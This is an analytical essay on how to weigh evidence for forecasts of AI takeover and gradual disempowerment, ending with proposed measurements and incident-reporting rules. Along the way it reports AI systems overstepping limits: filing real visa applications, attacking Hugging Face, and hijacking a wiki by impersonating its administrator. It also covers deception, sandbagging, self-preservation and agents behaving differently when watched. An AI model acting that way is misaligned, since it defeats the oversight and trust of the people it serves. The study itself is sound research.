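The ratios for persuasion and incidents are probably too high. AI became more persuasive and incidents became more common largely because models improved and people used them more, and many people who reject the forecasts also expected both. If these two ratios are only 1.1 and 1.2, and the fundraiser's stays at 0.8, the three multiply to 1.056. The probability then rises from 10% to 10.5%, instead of 14.8%.

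The higher figure comes from double counting, or using the same information more than once. Somebody who starts at 10% because AI is advancing quickly has already included that advance in the 10%, so they can't treat every sign of it as new evidence.

Carlsmith gives the example of someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be alarmingly capable, and who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate today is 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). If the model turns out to be alarmingly capable, they should move to 50%, and go higher only if they also learn something about it that they had not expected. He also notes that people should never think it more than 50% likely that their own probability will later double. Someone who is at 10% but feels sure that next year's models will move them to 25% should already be above 10%.

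Double counting also happens when several findings have a common source. *Eastern Eye*, the Chinese site IT之家 and an OECD database all reported the July rise in incidents, and all three relied on the same observatory. Applying a likelihood ratio of 1.5 once raises a probability of 10% to 14.3%, but applying it three times, once for each report, raises it to 27%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper on automated forecasting, notes that multiplying the likelihoods of dependent observations over-counts the evidence.

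A shared source is easy to spot in news reports but much harder to spot in findings that look different, such as those on persuasion and rule-breaking. The second ratio should measure how much the rise in rule-breaking incidents adds for someone who already knows about the persuasion results and the better models behind them. Sceptics can also double-count evidence. An agent that fails at open-ended research and an agent that promotes a fundraiser to other bots may both suffer from poor judgment, and counting them as independent reasons for comfort would lower the probability too far.

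### What makes a finding strong

How much a finding should change a forecast's probability depends as much on the rival explanations as on the forecast itself. Suppose an attack like the one on Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening if the takeover forecast is true. If the only alternative were that agents have no tendency to break rules, the attack might have had a 10% chance under that alternative, perhaps through some accident. The attack would then be six times as likely if the forecast is true, and seeing it would raise the forecast's probability from 10% to 40%.

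But agents that pursue their tasks without restraint, and have no other goals, would also attack a company that seemed to hold useful clues. If this explanation makes up 70% of the possibilities in which the forecast is false, and also gives the attack a 60% chance, then the chance of the attack if the forecast is false is 45% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). The ratio falls to 1.33, and the probability of the forecast rises only to 12.9%. Leaving out this plausible explanation would have made the evidence look far stronger than it was.

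Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use this argument against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book cites cases of blackmail, cheating and flattery as signs that training gives AI systems "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so human-like drives explain the cases better. Critics have accused Barnett and colleagues' own company of endangering the world, which gives the three an interest in the answer. Human-like drives would be only limited comfort, because some people seek power.

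A test of what a model can do is often weak evidence of what it tends to do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In one, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The result shows that the model can hide what it knows. But a model with no hidden agenda would also follow the instruction, so the likelihood ratio for a hidden agenda is close to 1. The paper also suggests a harmless comparison for tests in which a model receives conflicting orders about shutting down. A model might waver just as much between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, in which case wavering about shutdown would be little evidence of a threat.

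"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then systematically recorded another chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Human help also weakens a famous anecdote about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test for bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

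Even accurate anecdotes can be weak evidence if nobody knows how many uneventful cases there were. If agents do something alarming once in a million tasks and people give them 100 million tasks a month, there will be about 100 alarming incidents every month, so one more story hardly helps distinguish a dangerous trend from a rare fault. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts is therefore better evidence of frequency than the incidents collected from X. A single anecdote is strong evidence only against the claim that such a thing could never happen.

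In laboratory studies, researchers know how many runs they made but not whether the results apply elsewhere. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties, including deception, self-preservation and the ability of AI systems to copy themselves. They assessed whether each test measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold in real use. They found that no study did well on the last criterion. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability.

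Uuk and colleagues probably made the evidence look stronger than it was by favouring influential papers, since striking results attract more attention than null ones. However, they covered only models from mid-2025 or earlier. The break-ins of 2026, which happened on real systems, fill part of that gap but lack the controlled comparisons that could reveal a motive. Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents with altered clues combine some of the realism of incidents with some of the control of experiments. Uuk and colleagues left out the loss of control that comes from delegation, so their grade doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment.

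### When nothing happens

Barnett and colleagues argue that the lack of trouble is also evidence, because millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office could be planning to poison the staff, they write, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They made this argument in November 2025, before the summer's break-ins, but those incidents did not reveal such a plot either.

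How much comfort to take from a quiet period depends on how probable it would be if the forecast were true. A power-seeking system might, as Carlsmith's original report points out, keep behaving well long after its release. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, should leave traces from early on, such as officials who stop overruling the software and organisations that can't take decisions back. Suppose five years pass in which nobody finds AI systems holding or seeking influence that people can't easily withdraw. With illustrative numbers again:

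| Forecast | Chance of a quiet five years if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 5.3% |

The same years without incident nearly halve the probability of the gradual forecast but barely change the probability of the takeover forecast. This makes the takeover forecast harder to refute, but not more likely. The lack of incidents gives a reader who starts at 1% no reason to raise that estimate.

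The 40% estimate for gradual disempowerment also depends on people looking for the signs. If nobody measures how often reviewers miss an AI system's mistakes, five years without reports of missed mistakes is very weak evidence that few were missed. Uuk and colleagues add that the most severe failures may be impossible to detect once a system is in use, and they warn against treating weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

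Some people who fear a takeover have used this difficulty to dismiss any evidence against their view. Carlsmith remembers one who would accept empirical arguments for concern "but only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning arguments from theory alone. That breaks the rules of probability, because if a finding would make a forecast more likely, its absence must make the forecast less likely. Suppose the forecast has a 10% probability to begin with, and the chance of catching an agent secretly building up lasting influence within two years is 30% if the forecast is true and 10% if it is false. Catching one would raise the forecast's probability to 25%, and catching none would lower it to about 8%. The fall is smaller than the rise because there was an 88% chance of catching none.

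Worry can still rise for a while without inconsistency. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, you expect to see a sign if the river is safe. If no sign appears, your risk rises to 10%. If the waterfall then proves small, your risk falls to zero. People who think advanced AI is likely but takeover is unlikely are in a similar position, and should expect to grow somewhat more worried as the technology arrives. But a jump from 8% to 50% would need evidence about the size of the waterfall.

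Defenders of a takeover forecast can make it easier to test by saying in advance what they expect to see before a takeover, and how far they would lower their estimate if it didn't appear. For example, if training gives agents a desire for power, some agents should have that desire before they are good at hiding it, so clumsy attempts to gain power should come first. *AI 2027* describes a warning sign of this kind, in which Agent-4's copies do better on safety tasks after researchers add noise. A forecaster who predicts clumsy attempts from models of a stated ability, and then sees none, can still argue that agents learned to hide the desire before they first acted on it. But that argument adds another condition to the forecast, and its probability has to be multiplied with the others.

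## Measurements that would change the assessment

One way to find out which evidence matters is to ask people on both sides what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 and published the results in 2024. Its questions were mostly about catastrophe, so testing forecasts of influence requires some different measurements.

### The search for decisive questions

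In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks. Eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptical. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

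Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

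The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030. The one expected to narrow their disagreement most was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. In a typical pair, the worried participant put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the sceptic put it at 0.2%. If the answer was yes, the worried participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's would hardly change, which would widen the gap. If the answer was no, the worried participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Both thought no was more likely, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink, but only by about one percentage point, or 5% of its size.

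There are reasons to expect this result. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. To be consistent, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% must also think there is no more than a one in ten chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. Joint projects between academic rivals have mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

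Some popular questions made no difference to the median member of either group, such as whether American economic growth would average 4% a year or whether the government would require tests before AI systems were deployed. The most informative question for each group, among those that would be resolved by 2030, was whether people the group already trusted would change their minds.

AI has since solved new mathematical problems, which resolves one of the weaker questions. The median worried participant had given this a 10% chance by 2030 and the median sceptic 20%, but both had said it would hardly affect their estimates. The best question is still open. The small, fragile rogue deployments that METR considered plausible in early 2026 would not meet its requirement that AI avoid deactivation. One sceptic had warned that models might barely meet the conditions, or might have the abilities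 without using them.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe the institute's second method in *Conditional Trees*. They asked AI experts to build simple networks of questions in which each answer changes the probability of the next. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asked the public the four most informative questions, as well as the main question of whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100.

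Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, a question closer to forecasts of influence. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, so the typical sceptic also expected AI to gain that much influence, but about four centuries later.

### Seven measurements in order of importance

A measurement is most useful when people who accept a forecast and people who reject it expect different results. Suppose those who expect gradual disempowerment give a 60% chance that at least a quarter of organisations will fail when they try to manage without an AI system, and those who reject the forecast give 15%. If these figures are right, a failure rate of at least a quarter would raise the forecast's probability from 10% to 31%, and a lower rate would reduce it to 5%.

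If the first group gives a 90% chance that businesses run by agents will make a profit, and the second gives 80%, profits would raise the probability only from 10% to 11%. Losses would lower it to 5%, but neither group expects them. These percentages are illustrative. The table ranks seven measurements from most to least useful, based on a rough judgement of how far the two groups' predictions differ.

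| Measurement | What is counted, and out of what | Result that raises the probability | Result that lowers it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Withdrawal exercises | Exercises in which staff successfully do an AI system's work for a week, out of all those planned; days of delay | A quarter fail, delays double in two years, or agents prove able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation* | 95% succeed for three years and delays don't grow | Only well-prepared organisations may volunteer |
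| 2. Influence-seeking that doesn't help the task | Runs in which an agent takes influence it doesn't need, out of all runs that offer it | Over 5%, or a developer tries to disable a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power* | Under 0.1%, even for large prizes | The agent may recognise the test |
| 3. Decisions without human sign-off | Decisions on benefits, credit, hiring or medical treatment that nobody examined, out of all such decisions; days needed to resume them by hand | Over half, and resuming takes more than three months | Resuming takes less than a week, even if the share rises | People may sign without examining the case |
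| 4. Following worse advice | People who follow advice that researchers randomly made worse, out of everyone who received it | Within 5 points of the rate for good advice after a year's use | No more than half the rate for good advice | Researchers can ethically test only low-stakes advice |
| 5. Serious unauthorised acts | Acts per million agent-hours | The rate doubles from one generation of models to the next on similar work | The rate falls tenfold and outside audits find few missed cases | Better detection can look like worse conduct |
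| 6. Lasting persuasion | Average change in opinion after six months, across all unpaid users in a randomised trial | 5 points or more, or an AI heavily influences an election autonomously and intentionally* | Under 1 point despite repeated conversations | People who dislike the assistant may leave |
| 7. Agent-run organisations | Profit after all costs and human rescues per month, across all organisations started | Most make a profit for a year with less than one rescue a month | Most still need weekly rescues after two more generations of models | Curious customers or generous owners may keep them going |

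The thresholds marked with an asterisk come from Rosenberg and colleagues' questions. The others are proposals, and the exact numbers matter less than choosing them before the results are known.

### Withdrawal and sign-off

Withdrawal exercises rank first because they bear on both families of forecast and either result would be informative. If agents obstruct an exercise, that supports forecasts of a takeover. If they stop at once but the staff can't do the work, that supports forecasts of gradual disempowerment. Organisers should therefore record why each exercise failed, and record how long the agents took to stop separately from how long people took to restore the service.

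The success rate for exercises in which organisations suspend an AI system has to include cancelled exercises in the denominator. Suppose 20 ministries each plan to suspend a system for a week. Eight cancel because they fear the disruption, and 11 of the remaining 12 succeed. The success rate is 92% of the exercises that went ahead but 55% of those planned. The ministries that cancelled may be the most dependent on AI, so leaving them out could hide that dependence.

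Suspending an AI system for a week may not reveal that staff have lost skills, because they can postpone difficult cases for a few days and an organisation that knows the date in advance can bring back retired employees. Occasional exercises at short notice would be a better test, although hospitals and power grids could safely suspend only part of a system at a time.

The share of decisions made without human sign-off is less informative by itself, because Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology also allows for a lot of routine automation, as long as people keep control of the system as a whole. The time needed to resume the work by hand better distinguishes that view from gradual disempowerment, because it should grow if gradual disempowerment is under way.

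To find out how carefully reviewers examine decisions, an organisation can plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and remove them before they affect anyone. If reviewers see 80% of decisions but catch only a quarter of the planted errors in them, they would catch about 20% of all errors (0.8 × 0.25).

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He predicted that people would then resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, and would rely on AI-written explanations to follow events. If he is right, the share of research decisions that people examine should fall sharply at the leading AI companies before it does elsewhere. Slower automation would count against his timetable, but not necessarily against his predictions about what would follow.

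### Influence that serves no purpose

The second measurement tests whether an agent seeks influence or only tries to finish its task. Researchers offer the agent something it is allowed to accept but doesn't need for the task, such as permanent access to an account or a say in choosing its successor. If agents accept more often as the offers grant more influence and as models become more capable, that would be strong evidence for takeover forecasts.

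The earlier office-task experiment, in which models took a useless shortcut once in 210 runs, was too small to show a very low rate. By a common rule of thumb, if no cases occur in *n* runs, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Even no cases in 210 runs would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to 1.4%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 varied runs without a case.

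Because an agent might refuse an offer of influence to avoid suspicion, researchers should make the same offer with and without signs of monitoring. If agents accept only when they see no signs of monitoring, that suggests they are concealing an interest in influence. If they refuse in both cases, they may have no such interest, or they may suspect they are being watched even when there are no signs of it.

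A positive result could also be misleading. A model might accept a permanent role because the offer's wording made it sound like part of the job. The comparison should therefore include harmless offers that are just as useless, such as a new colour scheme. If agents accept those just as often, they are probably being agreeable rather than seeking influence.

### Worse advice and HumanAgencyBench

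To measure reliance, researchers could have an assistant occasionally recommend a slower route or a slightly more expensive phone contract. They would choose at random who gets the worse advice and compensate them for any loss. If 76% of people follow good advice and 70% follow the worse advice, their own judgement is protecting very few of them. The British advice trial described earlier had no such comparison, so people may have followed its advice so often partly because it was good.

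Researchers should also track the gap over time. If it narrows among people who have used the assistant for a year, they are becoming less able or less willing to notice bad advice. The researchers would have to decide at random who uses an assistant, to rule out that trusting people keep using one for longer.

An existing tool measures the assistant's side of this relationship. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think help people stay in control of their lives. GPT-4.1 wrote the test messages and OpenAI's o3 graded the answers. For each kind of behaviour, every model received 500 messages:

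| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respecting the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Each answer starts with ten points and loses some for every fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result without being told the explanation, and an assistant that gives the explanation anyway loses seven points. In the tests on important decisions, the typical assistant expressed hesitation and then recommended what to do.

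The scores did not rise consistently with capability. Some Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, which measures whether a model declines to become a user's partner or professional adviser, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Anthropic was therefore able to build models with this behaviour, and later released one that mostly lacked it. Its models also had the highest scores overall but the lowest for respecting unusual values, such as a preference for palindromes over money, so a single combined score would hide important differences.

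The grading seems reasonably sound for something so subjective. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. But human ratings aren't a firm standard when people agree with each other this little. Some users would also dispute the criteria, since an expert may prefer an immediate answer rather than a clarifying question.

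HumanAgencyBench scores an assistant's single replies to invented English messages. It doesn't measure reliance, which builds up over months and shows in what users do, so a model could get a perfect score and still have users who follow all its advice. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials in education as a next step. A trial could give some students an assistant that encourages learning and others one that supplies answers, then compare how often each group notices a planted mistake.

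### Incidents per hour

Counts of unauthorised acts need a definition and a denominator. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a definition that American federal agencies supplied in October. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises the limits or human oversight that its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if it happened primarily because an outsider tricked the agent. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable risk of a control incident.

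The definition covers a case Anthropic disclosed the same month. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems had not been compromised.

The measured rate depends heavily on how researchers count such acts. The 20 applications could count as one incident or 20. If the 1,200 agents that communicated before the attack on Hugging Face had each run for a full week, they would have worked about 200,000 hours. Counting the attack as one incident would then give a rate of 5 per million agent-hours, while counting it once for each of the roughly 700 agents that joined in would give about 3,500. Researchers should publish both figures. They should also compare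 models only on similar work, because agents in hacking tests have far more opportunity to cause harm than agents that write emails.

Recent months can also look safer than they were because some incidents are discovered late. An Anthropic model sent the false report to Philadelphia's police in July, but Hoefer notes that the company did not detect it until late September, so a count published in August would have missed it. This measurement ranks below the first four because both sides expect some serious incidents, and a falling rate could mean only that agents have become better at hiding them.

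### Persuasion and profit

Measurements of lasting persuasion would change the assessment even less, because many people who reject takeover forecasts accept that AI can change opinions. A good trial would randomly assign volunteers to one of several existing assistants with different leanings, without paying them to keep using it. Researchers would compare everyone assigned to each assistant, including those who stopped using it.

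Results so far differ on how long AI persuasion lasts. In the British policy experiments, most of AI's effect had faded by the follow-up. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Persuasion may last longer when it corrects a specific factual belief than when it changes an opinion on policy, so a trial should test both.

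Businesses run by agents come last because they mainly test autonomy, which many sceptics already expect to improve. Investigators should count every business that started, since the failures may disappear before anyone studies them. They should also record each time a person supplied money, repaired an account or found a customer. Steady profits without this help would show that agents can obtain resources by themselves, but not that they want influence.

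### Who holds the data

AI developers hold most of the data on agent-hours, incidents and unreleased models. Outside researchers can test public models for influence-seeking, but they need permission to test the more capable models that companies have not released. They can also run trials of AI persuasion and advice with volunteers, though only the companies can see how hundreds of millions of people use their assistants.

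Most access still depends on agreements with the companies, but the terms improved during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days later. Anthropic could still remove private information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether the review's conclusions depended on the missing material.

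With that access, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold set in advance is therefore only a partial safeguard if the company that set it also decides whether its models have reached it.

Governments have begun to ask for incident reports. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the federal agencies' detailed guidance is voluntary. In it, the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and share information with them about incidents and near-misses. None of this guarantees that the public will see the incident figures. Hoefer notes that a candid report could help someone suing the company, which gives companies a reason to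 write less.

New York's RAISE Act goes further. It requires developers of the largest models to follow safety protocols and report incidents, and it created an office to enforce these rules. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the act still misses important cases. Coverage depends on the money and computing power used to train a model, so the act can overlook an agent built on a smaller one. The developer of a freely downloadable model also can't see what other people's copies do. Matias and Zhang propose rules based on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, with reports from everyone in the supply chain. They add that no standards yet exist for reporting AI incidents, so figures from different companies may not be comparable.

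Delays in disclosure are another problem. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and imitated its administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue", but sceptics and people who fear a takeover both need prompt and complete records.

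Most of the data on human sign-off and withdrawal exercises, in which staff work without the AI, belong to the organisations that use it. Laws that require developers to report incidents don't require an insurer to publish how many claims its staff examine, or how long they would need to resume the work by hand. But an insurer or ministry can measure both without the developer's permission. An insurer could start by switching off the agents in one office for a day and counting the claims its staff settle.
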